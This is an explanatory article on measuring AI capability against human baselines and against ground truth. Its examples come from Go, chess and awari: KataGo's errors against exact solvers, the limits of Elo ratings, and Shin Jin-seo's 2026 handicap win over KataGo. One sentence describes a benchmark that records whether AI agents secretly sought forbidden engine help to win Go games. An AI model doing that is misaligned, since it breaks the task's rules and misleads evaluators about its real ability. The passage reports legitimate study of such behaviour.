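# Measuring AI capability against humans and against ground truth

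## Two ways to say how good an AI system is

AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do and how reliably it does it. Evaluators report the result in two main ways. A human-relative measure compares the system with people, for example by its win rate against professional players or the share of experts who prefer its work. A ground-truth measure compares the system's answers with the correct ones, which do not depend on what any evaluator believes. A board position with a proven result has a ground truth, and a forecast gets one when the event happens or fails to happen.

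Many tests score an AI system against an answer key, the set of answers that the test's makers recorded as right. A key can contain mistakes, so full marks do not guarantee a perfect performance. Developers also now frequently compare a language model's result on a benchmark, a standard set of problems, with a human "average". *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that the resulting headlines contradict one another and that the people behind any such average are a specific and biased sample.

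Educators faced the same choice in the 1960s, as the education researcher James Popham describes in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (ASCD, 2014). During the Second World War, the psychologist Robert Glaser tested trainees for bomber crews and compared each score with those of earlier trainees, the norm group. This approach, called norm-referenced measurement, suited the military because it had a limited number of places to fill. In the late 1950s Glaser took up programmed instruction, in which developers revised teaching materials until nearly every student learned the content. Almost everyone then scored close to full marks, so a student's rank carried hardly any information. In 1963 Glaser therefore proposed criterion-referenced measurement, which compares a score with a defined body of knowledge or skill.

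Popham gives the example of a spelling test drawn from 250 hard words. A criterion-referenced interpretation of a student's result is that the student has mastered 90% of the words. A norm-referenced interpretation of the same result might place the student at the 30th percentile or the 98th, depending on how the norm group did. Popham insists that the labels describe interpretations, not tests, since the same marked papers support both. An AI system's answers to a benchmark can also be interpreted either way.

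Human-relative measures correspond closely to norm-referenced ones, and ground-truth measures to criterion-referenced ones, with two cautions. First, a percentage correct depends on which questions are in the test. Burden (2024) observes in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that a system scoring 80% is probably better than one scoring 50%, but that neither may be any good if the questions were trivially easy. Second, a dictionary settles the answer key for a spelling test, but in medicine or law the people who write the key can be wrong.

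### A worked example

Suppose that the best available experts and one model take two tests of 1,000 questions each, and that both answer keys are correct.

| | Experts right | Model right | Model compared with experts | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 700 | 800 | Superhuman | 1 in 5 |
| Test B | 990 | 980 | Below human | 1 in 50 |

The model does better than the human experts on test A, where it gets 20% of the questions wrong, and worse than them on test B, where it gets 2% wrong. Which measure matters depends on the decision. A manager choosing between the experts and the model should use the model for the work in test A and the experts for the work in test B. A manager who wants to use the model's answers without checking them should be far more concerned about the work in test A, because the model's error rate there is ten times as high.

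The totals also don't show which questions the model misses. On test A, the experts miss 300 questions and the model misses 200. Although the model has the higher score, all 200 of its errors could be among the 700 questions that the experts answer correctly.

Burden lists four things "superhuman" could mean: better than the average person, the average expert, any human, or the collective ability of humanity. Here it means better than the best people under stated conditions. A system can be superhuman in this sense and still make errors.

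### What people do in an evaluation

People can take three roles in an evaluation: opponent or comparator, judge, and source of the answer key.

Human opponents play against the system, as professionals do in matches with Go programs, while comparators take the same test separately, and their result becomes the human baseline reported next to the model's score. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes human performance used this way as a floor that puts a system's result into perspective. Forecasting studies also use people as comparators, and they measure models against both humans and ground truth, because later events show how often the people and the models were right.

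Human judges rate the system's output or choose between two versions. Researchers who evaluate generated text have long treated human judgement as the gold standard, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*. They check how well automatic metrics correlate with human ratings, then use the metrics to decide which models to put through the more expensive human evaluation. A score from judges is human-relative even when no person competes with the system, because it depends on what people approve of.

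The third role, writing the answer key, is the easiest to overlook because the people who do it don't appear in the result. As Burden notes, the rules of Go determine the winner, but experts have to create the test data for a program that looks for breast cancer in mammograms. If those experts mislabelled 5 scans in every 100, a program that read every scan correctly would score 95%, while one that matched all the experts' labels, including the wrong ones, would score 100%.

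*AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) gave an older classification, dividing the field into human discrimination, problem benchmarks and peer confrontation. These roughly match judges, answer keys and opponents, except that the peers may be other programs.

### Go and the AlphaGo matches

The rules of Go determine who has won, without a judge or an answer key. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a board, usually 19 lines by 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty intersection next to it. Each player aims to control more of the board than the opponent. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes a scoring system in which players get one point for each intersection they occupy or surround at the end. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives compensation called komi, typically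 7.5 points, where the half point prevents ties.

When two Go players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and begins with extra stones on the board. The number of these handicap stones needed to make the games even measures the gap between the players. Organisers used handicap stones in a 2026 match against a machine.

The winner of a Go game is known as ground truth, but the quality of the winner's moves is much harder to establish because nobody knows what perfect play looks like on the full board. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) cite an estimate of about 10^172 possible states in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* and regard optimal play as intractable. A win over a professional is therefore evidence of the program's strength relative to that professional, but only indirect evidence of how close it is to perfect play.

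The claim that machines are superhuman at Go goes back to AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul, with no handicap stones and a komi of 7.5. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2016), described Lee in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* as the top player of the past decade. Lee won the fourth game after a move that commentators called brilliant, which AlphaGo followed with a mistake. In May 2017 a later version, which DeepMind rated three stones stronger, beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, by three games to none in Wuzhen, winning the first by half a point. Fortune (2017) quoted Ke as saying that AlphaGo now "plays like the God of Go". That presumably means perfect play, which three wins over the best human cannot establish.

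### How KataGo chooses a move

DeepMind retired AlphaGo after the Ke Jie match. Much of the later research uses KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu that works on similar principles, combining a neural network with search.

The network takes a board position and returns two main outputs. The policy output assigns each legal move a probability of being a good one. The value output estimates the chance of winning. The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time. Each addition is a playout. A playout starts from the current position and steps down the tree, at every point taking the move for which this sum is largest, in the version that Wu gives:

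V + 1.1 × P × √(total playouts) / (1 + N)

V is the average evaluation of the positions already explored beyond the move, P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of playouts that have gone through it, and the total is the number of playouts through all the moves available at that point. V draws the search towards moves that have done well so far, while the rest of the sum draws it towards moves with a high policy probability and few playouts.

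Suppose 100 playouts have split 80 to 20 between two moves. The move with 80 playouts has V = 0.55 and P = 0.6, so its sum is about 0.63. The move with 20 has V = 0.50 and P = 0.3, so its sum is about 0.66. The second move gets the next playout because its sum is higher, which lets the search check whether its average is too low. When a playout reaches a position not yet in the tree, the program adds it, the network evaluates it, and the program includes that evaluation in the average of every move that led there. At the end, KataGo favours the move with the largest branch.

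KataGo trains by playing against itself, starting from random moves and without human games. The policy output learns to match the moves the search ranked highest, and the value output learns to predict who won. Wu's main run took 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors and produced about 4.2 million games.

Visits are the number of positions the program examines before it moves, and are nearly the same as playouts. More visits usually mean stronger play, so the claim that KataGo is superhuman is incomplete without the number of visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that the strongest network they studied was superhuman above 128 playouts per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold at 64 visits for a later network.

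### Elo ratings

These estimates rest on the Elo system, which came from chess. It gives each player one number, fitted to game results, so that the difference between two numbers predicts the expected score. For players A and B with ratings Ra and Rb:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives 0.91. The formula also converts a score into a rating lead. AlphaGo's four wins in five games against Lee correspond to a lead of about 240 points.

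The Elo formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction, so a rating alone does not show how far a player is from perfect play. In some small games, a program that plays perfectly can serve as a reference point. Hex is a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides, and a program called MoHex plays it perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) sets MoHex's rating to zero, so every other rating shows the distance from perfect play. Full-board Go has no perfect player to use as a reference.

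The rating system assumes that one number per player predicts every pairing. If A is 200 points above B, and B is 200 above C, then A must be 400 above C, so expected scores of 0.76 for A against B and for B against C imply 0.91 for A against C. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. If one player always chooses rock, another paper and the third scissors, they would have equal ratings and predicted scores of 0.5, although the result of every pairing is certain.

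The assumption can fail even without a cycle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, construct games in which the first player narrowly beats both others, while the second beats the third almost always. If the narrow win probability is 0.55 and the large one is 0.95, the first player expects 1.10 points from one game against each opponent, and the second expects 1.40. Elo therefore rates the second player higher and wrongly predicts that it will beat the first.

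KataGo's rating on the human scale depends heavily on this assumption, because Wang and colleagues reached it through a chain of other programs. They began with Facebook's ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. They assumed it would beat the strongest living player, rated 3845, at least 90% of the time, which put its rating at 4245 or more. They then added and subtracted the measured and extrapolated rating gaps between versions of ELF OpenGo and KataGo. This gave their KataGo network an estimated rating of about 2738 without search, the level of a weak professional, and 4500 with 512 playouts. A 655-point lead over the top human predicts a score of about 98 out of 100 games. The researchers acknowledge that the 90% figure is generous, because 20 wins out of 20 show, at 95% confidence, only that ELF OpenGo would beat those professionals at least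 83% of the time.

### Average-case and worst-case performance

A rating summarises a player's results against the opponents it has played. It is a measure of average-case performance, which is how well a system does on typical inputs or opponents. Worst-case performance is how well the system does on inputs or opponents chosen to make it fail. If s(x) is the system's expected score on input x, and p(x) is how often x occurs, the average case is the sum of p(x) × s(x) over all inputs, and the worst case is the smallest s(x).

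The two can differ greatly. A model that fails on one question in 10,000 has an average score of 99.99%, but a person who finds that question can make the model fail as often as they like. Burden asks whether Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, would count as good at chess if it could defeat a world champion but also lose to an amateur.

Tseng and colleagues list several reasons to expect a smaller gap in Go: Go programs are far stronger than people on average, an attacker can only play legal moves, and the game is adversarial by nature, so a program trains against an opponent that is trying to win. Theory also supports this expectation, because idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which in a game like Go is a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But actual training may stop well short of that equilibrium, and KataGo has lost to opponents that researchers trained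 to beat it.

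## Superhuman programs tested against perfect play

Perfect play on a full Go board is unknown, but computers can work it out for some late positions and for some simpler games from start to finish. In these cases researchers can measure directly how far a superhuman program falls short of perfect play.

### Solving a game

Solving a game means finding a strategy that guarantees the best possible result against every opponent. That result is the game's value. Each position also has a value, and a correct move preserves it. In a winning position, for example, any move that still wins is correct, even if it takes longer to win than another move.

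The basic method is minimax search. A program starts from finished games, whose results follow from the rules, and works backwards, giving each position the value of the best move open to the player whose turn it is. No step depends on human judgement, so the answer is ground truth. But the program has to cover every position that matters, which is impossible for full-size chess or Go. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) lists the exceptions in Go: very small boards, such as 5 by 5, and endgames with a special mathematical structure.

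Self-play shows that the best programs make mistakes. Two perfect players who always started from the same position would get the same result every time. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) point out in *On the Road to Perfection?* that the strongest chess and Go programs get varied results against themselves, so some of their moves must be wrong, though the results don't show which moves or how many.

### How an exact Go solver works

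Chess gets simpler as pieces leave the board, so programmers can store the value of every position with only a few pieces left. Go offers no such shortcut, because the board fills up. Late in a Go game, however, most of the board belongs securely to one player, and what remains is a set of small, separate contests. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used a solver that takes advantage of this. It works in four steps:

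1. It finds the safe stones, which the opponent cannot capture, and the territory they enclose.
2. It divides the rest of the board into local games that do not affect one another.
3. It searches each local game separately and calculates its combinatorial value, which records what either player can gain there at every stage.
4. It compares the available moves by their incentive, meaning the improvement that each one makes to the position.

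Dividing the position into local games greatly reduces the solver's work. If ten areas have six moves left in each, those 60 moves can be interleaved in about 2 × 10^53 ways, but the solver only has to search ten short games and compare the results. It can handle puzzles whose solutions are more than 60 moves long.

The comparison in the fourth step is often easy. If one area is worth 6 points to whoever moves there first, another is worth 4, and neither leaves anything further to play for, the 6-point move is at least as good regardless of the rest of the board. The solver plays it without more searching. The order of other moves depends on the rest of the board. For example, a move that gains 3 points at once may be better or worse than one that gains 2 and threatens to gain 10 more. In such cases the solver runs a minimax search over the leading candidates.

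### KataGo against the solver

Husna and Müller began with 22 puzzles from *Mathematical Go*, a 1994 book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so a single mistake can lose the game. Müller had earlier modified the puzzles so that the solver could process them, using safe stones to clearly separate the contested areas while keeping the local values the same.

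Two larger test sets came from these puzzles. The "perfect games" set has 126 positions, which are all the positions that occurred when the solver played out nine of the modified puzzles against itself. The other set has 371 positions, made from parts of a single puzzle, C.11.

Husna and Müller tested a strong KataGo network and a weak one. Their self-play ratings were about 13,489 and 7,098, on a scale that has no connection with human ratings. A move counted as correct if it was among the solver's optimal moves. This table gives the percentage of correct moves, averaged over five runs:

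| Positions | Number | Weak network, no search | Strong network, no search | Weak network, 100 visits | Strong network, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 40.0 | 58.2 | 43.6 | 73.6 |
| Modified puzzles | 22 | 35.5 | 61.8 | 40.9 | 77.3 |
| Perfect games | 126 | 78.4 | 94.3 | 84.0 | 98.3 |
| C.11 subsets | 371 | 95.8 | 99.6 | 97.4 | 99.7 |

Researchers estimate that KataGo overtakes the best human players at roughly 100 visits of search. At that setting, the strong network still chose a wrong move in about a quarter of the original puzzles.

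The much higher scores in the lower half of the table are partly due to easier positions. Many of these positions have four to ten winning moves, while the puzzles have one or two. The perfect games also get simpler as the solver settles one area after another.

The scores also depend on how a correct move is defined. Husna and Müller repeated the test on positions where one incentive beats all the others, and checked whether KataGo found a move with that incentive or only one that still won. With the strong network and 100 visits, KataGo found a winning move in 97.6% of these perfect-game positions but a best-incentive move in only 85.0%. For the C.11 subsets, the figures were 100% and 73.8%. KataGo's value output estimates the chance of winning, so its training does little to make it distinguish the best winning move from the others.

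The researchers also had KataGo play the winning side against the solver. It won 90.8% of games that started from the perfect-game positions and all of those from the C.11 subsets. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* reports 109 wins and 11 losses from 120 perfect-game positions. The solver won all 120 when it had the winning side. KataGo's search was 500 visits according to the paper but 100 according to the talk.

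A program that finds the correct move 98.3% of the time can lose 9% of its games, because each game requires several correct moves in a row. If every decision were independent and had a 98.3% chance of being right, KataGo would make six correct decisions in a row about 90% of the time.

### When more search makes the choice worse

Searching longer did not reliably fix these mistakes. Husna and Müller doubled the search limit ten times, from 100 visits to 102,400. The weak network improved steadily but reached only about 60% on the original and modified puzzles. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. Husna and Müller suggest that in several of the endgames, finding a correct move depended largely on chance even with a very long search.

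In the original version of puzzle C.3, White's only winning move is at K1. The strong network's policy output gave K1 a probability of about 10% and three losing moves 35%, 17% and 11%. The search switched between those three and had still not chosen K1 after 200,000 visits. It estimated White's chance of winning at about 30% to 34%, though White always wins with perfect play.

The modified version of C.11 has four winning moves. KataGo began to select one of them after about 1,600 visits, but in longer searches it switched to a losing move. Its estimated win rates for the losing moves stayed high throughout.

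The way KataGo searches suggests an explanation. If the network evaluates won and lost positions similarly, extra visits keep averaging the same error unless the search reaches positions that the network judges correctly. Husna and Müller trace many of the mistakes to long corridors of empty points with similar values, where KataGo often made a simple capture worth slightly less than the best move.

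These puzzles are artificial in that their contested areas are independent and the margin is always half a point. In an ordinary game the areas can interact, and a player who is ten points ahead can make small endgame errors and still win. The sample is also narrower than its size suggests, since all 126 perfect-game positions come from nine puzzles. The study has no human baseline, and professionals might do worse than KataGo on the same puzzles. The results therefore show only that KataGo does not play perfectly, and it could still be superhuman.

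### Chess engines and endgame tablebases

Chess allows a much larger test. An endgame tablebase is a database that stores the value of every position with a given set of pieces, along with the moves that preserve that value. Tablebases are complete for all positions with up to seven pieces, kings included.

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program built on the same principles as KataGo. Excluding trivial endings, they used every legal three-piece and four-piece position in which the player to move could win or draw but could also make a mistake. A mistake was a move that turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

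Leela made no mistakes in three-piece endings when it used its strong network and 400 simulations per move (a simulation is much the same as a playout). The six four-piece endings contain about 20.6 million test positions. Without search, the weak network made mistakes in 10% of these positions and the strong network in 0.23%. With 400 simulations per move, the strong network made 714 mistakes, or about one in 29,000 positions.

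Search was far more effective here than in the Go puzzles. It removed all the mistakes in positions where the outcome was only a few moves away. In some harder positions, a short search made play worse. In one, the network's policy favoured the winning move, but the search chose a drawing move until it had run about 2,700 simulations. In another, Leela needed about 12,000 simulations to find a win. But in every chess example that Haque and colleagues followed, a longer search eventually found a correct move, whereas KataGo never found one in puzzle C.3.

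In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) added Stockfish, a leading engine with a smaller network than Leela's and a different kind of search, and included a 1% sample of some five-piece endings. To make the comparison fair, they set both engines to an Elo rating of 2850, the highest Stockfish offered. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawing ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. Searching 400 positions greatly reduced both engines' mistakes in the four endings where the researchers tried it.

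Some of the errors were ones that people rarely make and might not think to look for. When White has a queen and a rook against a single pawn, a human player would normally take the pawn if possible. Stockfish's network on its own made mistakes in 2,388 of the nearly one million winning positions in this ending, and in 87% of those mistakes the pawn was under attack.

### Awari, a game solved from the first move

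Endgame tests don't examine the opening or middle of the game. Play can be checked at every stage in awari, an African board game in which players move 48 stones around 12 pits and capture them. In *Awari Is Solved*, Romein and Bal (2002) calculated the value of all 889 billion positions by working backwards from the end, which took 144 processors 51 hours. They found that the game is a draw with perfect play.

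They then checked the games from a tournament in 2000 between Marvin and Softwari, two programs of world-champion level that people had expected to play almost perfectly. Marvin chose a correct move 82% of the time and Softwari 87%. The programs made some of the errors while still following their opening books, and sometimes went wrong as early as the third move. Three replies to a popular first move avoided losing, though specialists had believed that only one did.

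Romein and Bal used a stricter standard than the chess studies. They counted a move as wrong if it gave up even one stone compared with the best move, whether or not the game's result changed. On average, Marvin lost 0.27 stones per move and Softwari 0.25. At that rate, they estimated, either program would lose to the database by about 27 stones to 21.

Marvin won the tournament by 4.5 points to 3.5, although it had a lower share of correct moves and lost more stones per move than its opponent. It won the deciding game despite making 13 wrong moves. Eight games are too few to show which program was stronger, but they show that a match result and a comparison with perfect play can rank two players in opposite orders.

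### How far the results generalise

On solved positions, superhuman engines make mistakes at rates ranging from about one in 29,000, for Leela on four-piece chess endings, to about one in four, for KataGo on the original Go puzzles. Much of that range comes from the choice of positions, so neither number is an estimate of how often these programs make mistakes in a normal game.

The direction of the sample's bias is unclear. The Go puzzles are unusually difficult, while most of the chess positions are simple. Haque and colleagues also found that Leela's network made more errors at depths where the tablebase has few positions, and they suspect training covered those cases less well. If so, programs will score worse on positions that rarely come up in play than on common ones. Awari avoids the sampling problem because its solution covers entire games, but the programs tested are more than 25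 years old. For chess middlegames, where no solution exists, researchers can look for evaluations that contradict one another, though this finds only some errors.

### Exploitability

The share of correct moves treats all mistakes alike, whether or not an opponent can take advantage of them. Exploitability measures how much a strategy loses, compared with perfect play, to the opponent best suited to beating it. For a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, with value v under perfect play:

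exploitability of a strategy = v − (its expected result against the opponent that does best against it)

A perfect strategy has an exploitability of zero. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, v is 0. No opponent can exploit a player who chooses each option a third of the time. If a player instead chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, so the exploitability is 0.25 points per game. The same player breaks even against an opponent who chooses each option equally often, so those games don't reveal the weakness.

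The best-known measurements come from poker. In 2015 Bowling and colleagues announced that they had essentially solved heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form with fixed bet sizes. Their program's strategy had an exploitability above zero, but too small to detect reliably in a lifetime of play. No-limit hold'em, where players choose how much to bet, was too large for the same calculation. Lisý and Bowling therefore tested competitive no-limit programs against a simplified exploiting opponent, whose winnings give a minimum figure for exploitability. They found that the programs were highly exploitable, even though they had done well against one another. These programs date from the mid-2010s, so the result is no guide to current ones.

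Later work has moved towards training opponents to exploit the program being tested. Timbers and colleagues did this in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), and a trained adversary that beats KataGo likewise sets a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability.

The solver's games against KataGo also set a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. KataGo started from won positions and kept the win in 90.8% of them, so its exploitability from those positions is at least 0.092 wins per game. The true figure could be much higher, because the solver plays as if its opponent were perfect and does not steer the game towards the kinds of position that KataGo misjudges.

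### Superhuman engines as answer keys

No solver works on ordinary Go positions, so researchers testing language models on them need another answer key. Several recent studies use KataGo's evaluations. This makes sense when the tested systems are far weaker than KataGo, but the key contains KataGo's errors.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built KataGo-Bench-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 positions, for *Mixing Expert Knowledge*. A model's move is correct if it is among KataGo's candidate moves for the position. LoGos, a language model the researchers trained, scored 88.6%. The best of the general-purpose models they tested, all from 2024 or early 2025, scored 34.3%. A KataGo network trained to imitate the strongest amateurs and professionals scored 87.8%, and Ma and colleagues concluded that LoGos plays at a professional level.

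There are two reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. First, the key is lenient, since even a network that imitates beginners scored 67.4%. Second, KataGo had also labelled some 10 million positions used to train LoGos, and a later stage of training gave LoGos a higher reward for moves that KataGo ranked higher. LoGos therefore learned to match KataGo's lists, while the imitation networks learned from human games. Its slight lead over the network that imitates professionals may reflect closer agreement with KataGo rather than better play.

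Ma and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between models' scores on the benchmark and their Elo ratings from games against each other. This is good evidence that the benchmark separates weak players from strong ones, but it doesn't show that the individual answers are right.

For Puzzle C.3, a key listing KataGo's ten most probable moves would probably include K1, the only winning move, but also the three losing moves that the policy rated above it. A model that chose one of those three would get full marks. A key that accepted only KataGo's first choice would mark K1 as an error. A model that played better than KataGo in such positions would lose marks for it, so this kind of key becomes less useful as models approach KataGo's strength.

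*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (Chen, Deng and Paullada, 2026) reduced the problem by keeping only positions with a large difference between the moves. It tests atari, a threat to capture a group on the next turn, and sente, the initiative a player keeps when the opponent has to answer. The test uses 1,000 pairs of positions that differ in the location of one stone, so that a move gives atari in only one of them. The rules determine whether a move is atari, so that part of the answer key is ground truth. KataGo evaluated how good each move was, using 1,000 visits per query.

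A version of LoGos with further training recognised the change in only 14.6% of the pairs. In the positions without atari, it also tended to overrate the move that no longer made a threat. Its predicted win rates put that move and a much better one on opposite sides of 50% in only 8.7% of cases, and it ranked the two moves correctly in 19.5% of those.

KataGo's errors are unlikely to explain these results. In the positions without atari, the better move had to lead by at least 4 points on the board and 20 percentage points in win rate. C.3 would have failed that requirement, because KataGo gave its winning and losing moves almost the same win rate. These margins offer less protection against the larger misjudgements that trained adversaries provoke.

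How much the errors matter also depends on what the researchers want to measure. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to win 20 Go games from favourable positions and recorded whether they sought forbidden help. Repeated KataGo searches had confirmed that the positions were favourable, though the researchers note that this does not prove unique winning play. An error in judging a position could make an honest win harder than intended, but it would not change whether the agent had asked an engine for help.

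In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) used KataGo's predictions of who would control each point on the board to study how human professional play changed between 1980 and 2026. They called the engine an "evaluative oracle". To check that the predictions were not peculiar to KataGo, they compared them with those of Leela Zero, another Go program that learned by self-play. Agreement between the two makes it less likely that the predictions reflect a quirk of one network, but programs trained in such similar ways could share mistakes that only a comparison with solved positions would reveal.

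## Handicap games between people and machines

A solver can show that KataGo misplays certain endgames, but not how far KataGo is ahead of the best people over a whole game. Games without a handicap don't show this either if the machine always wins. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against professionals, which sets a minimum for its lead over them but no maximum, because a much stronger program would also have won all 20. A handicap gives the weaker player enough of an advantage to make the result uncertain again.

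### How a handicap measures a gap

The weaker player's chance of winning rises with the size of the handicap, and the gap between the players is the handicap at which that chance is 50%. Organisers can find it by starting with a guess, then raising the handicap when the weaker player loses and lowering it when they win. Amateur Go ranks work on this principle, since a difference of one rank corresponds to roughly one handicap stone.

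A handicap in Go can be extra points instead of stones. The American Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz, in *go lives* (2026), that he practises against KataGo in otherwise normal games with 35 extra points for himself. Organisers can also restrict the machine's time or hardware. In chess, the stronger player can start without a knight, a rook or the queen.

A gap in stones has no fixed equivalent in Elo points. An extra stone would decide nearly every game between two strong programs, which lose very few points on the board per game, but it makes little difference between beginners, who regularly lose 30 points in one exchange. When one player is a person, the handicap needed for an even game still measures the machine relative to a human. The handicap's advantage over a rating is that stones and points are part of the game, so it makes sense to ask how many stones a perfect player could give.

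### What a stone is worth

Fair komi on a full-size board is around 7 points, so moving first is worth about 7 points. If Black passed on the first turn, White would move first instead and would lead by about 7. Passing therefore loses Black about 14 points, which is the value of a full extra stone.

In a two-stone game, Black begins with two stones on the board and White moves next. The position is the same as if Black had moved, White had passed and Black had moved again. Black has the 7 points for moving first and another 14 for White's pass. In general:

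Black's lead ≈ (number of stones − ½) × 14 − komi

For two stones and a komi of half a point, the formula gives 20.5 points. Most estimates are somewhat lower, probably because a second free move adds less than the first. Morse puts the lead at 18 to 18.5 points. A Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), gives about 17. Efimenko, a student reviewing an online course, checked with a Go program and got 19 (*Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, 2026). A program's estimate is the predicted margin if both sides play as well as the program, so a person with the same lead should expect to lose some of it.

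### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against the program KataGo in Seoul. The Korea Baduk Association (baduk is Korean for Go) organised the match and The Korea Economic Daily hosted it, according to Morse's post *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* on the blog Live in the Future. The stakes were 300 million won and a Genesis car. Professionals had often played strong programs casually, but Morse knew of no earlier match that combined a top player, a superhuman program and serious prize money.

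Shin took two stones in every game, and KataGo received half a point of komi. Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and, according to 羊城晚报, could not calculate while Shin was thinking. Efimenko's course describes the stones and the extra time as an attempt to give both sides roughly equal chances.

| Game | Date | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | Shin resigned | 245 |
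| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

The move counts are from Korean newspapers. The Chinese report gives 299 moves for game 2.

KataGo opened game 1 with a very unusual move. By Morse's account, Shin thought this meant KataGo was trying to exploit him instead of choosing the best moves, and he played too defensively. He later felt he had to make up for it, started a fight in the centre and lost.

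In game 2 Shin chose the "flying knife", a long and complicated joseki (a known sequence of opening moves, usually in a corner). It filled a large area with moves that Shin had memorised, partly from studying KataGo, which left KataGo less room to catch up. Morse points out that KataGo's calculations don't allow for an opponent who knows a sequence by heart. KataGo attacked strongly in the middle of the game, and Shin told reporters that at one point he thought he was losing. He won after about 4 hours and 50 minutes.

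Shin won game 3 more comfortably. He built up territory, launched an attack at move 80 and kept most of his lead until the end. Even so, Live in the Future quotes him as saying afterwards, "It is impossible to beat AI on even terms at this point."

### How strong was this KataGo?

Twenty seconds a move should be enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level. Accounts differ on whether it ran on three or four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards, but either set-up should manage tens of thousands of playouts in that time, far more than that level requires. More time would have made it stronger, though each doubling of the search probably adds less than the one before.

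The handicap settings may have mattered more. KataGo has a setting for games against weaker opponents, called playout doubling advantage. Its developers trained it on games in which one side searched more positions, or used more playouts, than the other. At a value of 1, the program plays as if it had twice as many playouts as its opponent, and at 2, four times as many. It then tries aggressive moves that a player searching equally deeply would refute but a weaker player might not.

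It is unclear whether this mode was on. Morse believes the organisers had turned some of these features down for the match, which would explain why KataGo played less aggressively than he expected in games 2 and 3. But he found its opening move in game 1 extremely unlikely without the mode. Its search has a small random element, so he could not rule out that KataGo had played the move by chance.

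Without the mode, a two-stone game is an awkward task for KataGo. Its value output estimates the chance of winning against an opponent as strong as itself, and at that level an 18-point deficit is nearly hopeless. If every move has a very low estimated chance of winning, the estimates barely distinguish good practical chances from poor ones. KataGo also considers the expected score, which favours moves that lose by fewer points. Shin noticed something like this during the match. According to Live in the Future, he said of AI, "Even when it falls behind, it refuses to take low-probability gambits".

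### Was Shin the first to beat KataGo?

PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) reported that Shin "became the first human to defeat the AI platform KataGo" on 21 July. This is wrong as stated, because Shin had already won a game on 19 July, and he received a two-stone handicap each time. Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, had also beaten KataGo-based programs in even games some years earlier, using a strategy researchers discovered by training an opponent against KataGo. Morse says this strategy played no part in Shin's wins.

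Reporting on game 2 in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, 천 (2026) called Shin the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, though with a two-stone handicap.

Another strong program had lost an official two-stone game to a professional before KataGo did. In December 2019, Lee Sedol ended his career with three games against HanDol, a program from the Korean company NHN that had beaten five of South Korea's best players that January. Lee won the first game with two stones, lost the second without a handicap and lost the third with two stones, The Korea Times reported in *Go master Lee Se-dol drops to AI player in final career game*. The 2026 result was new because the professional won the match, and did so against a program that is probably much stronger than HanDol was.

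### What three games can establish

If two stones made each game even, Shin would have had a 50% chance of winning at least two of the three games. If his chance in each game were only 30%, he would still have won the match about 22% of the time.

A 95% confidence interval shows how little two wins in three games rule out. Let p be Shin's chance of winning a game under these conditions, and assume that the games are independent. The lower limit is the value of p at which two or more wins would happen only 2.5% of the time:

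3p² − 2p³ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.09

The upper limit is the value at which two or fewer wins would happen only 2.5% of the time:

1 − p³ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.99

Shin's chance of winning could therefore have been anywhere from about 9% to about 99%. With two stones, he could have been anywhere from 390 Elo points weaker than KataGo to 830 points stronger. The match supports the claim that two stones gave Shin a real chance, but it doesn't show that two stones would make the games even. He might need three, or only one.

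The independence assumption is also doubtful. Shin changed his strategy after the first game, so his chance of winning was probably higher in the other two, while KataGo did not learn between games.

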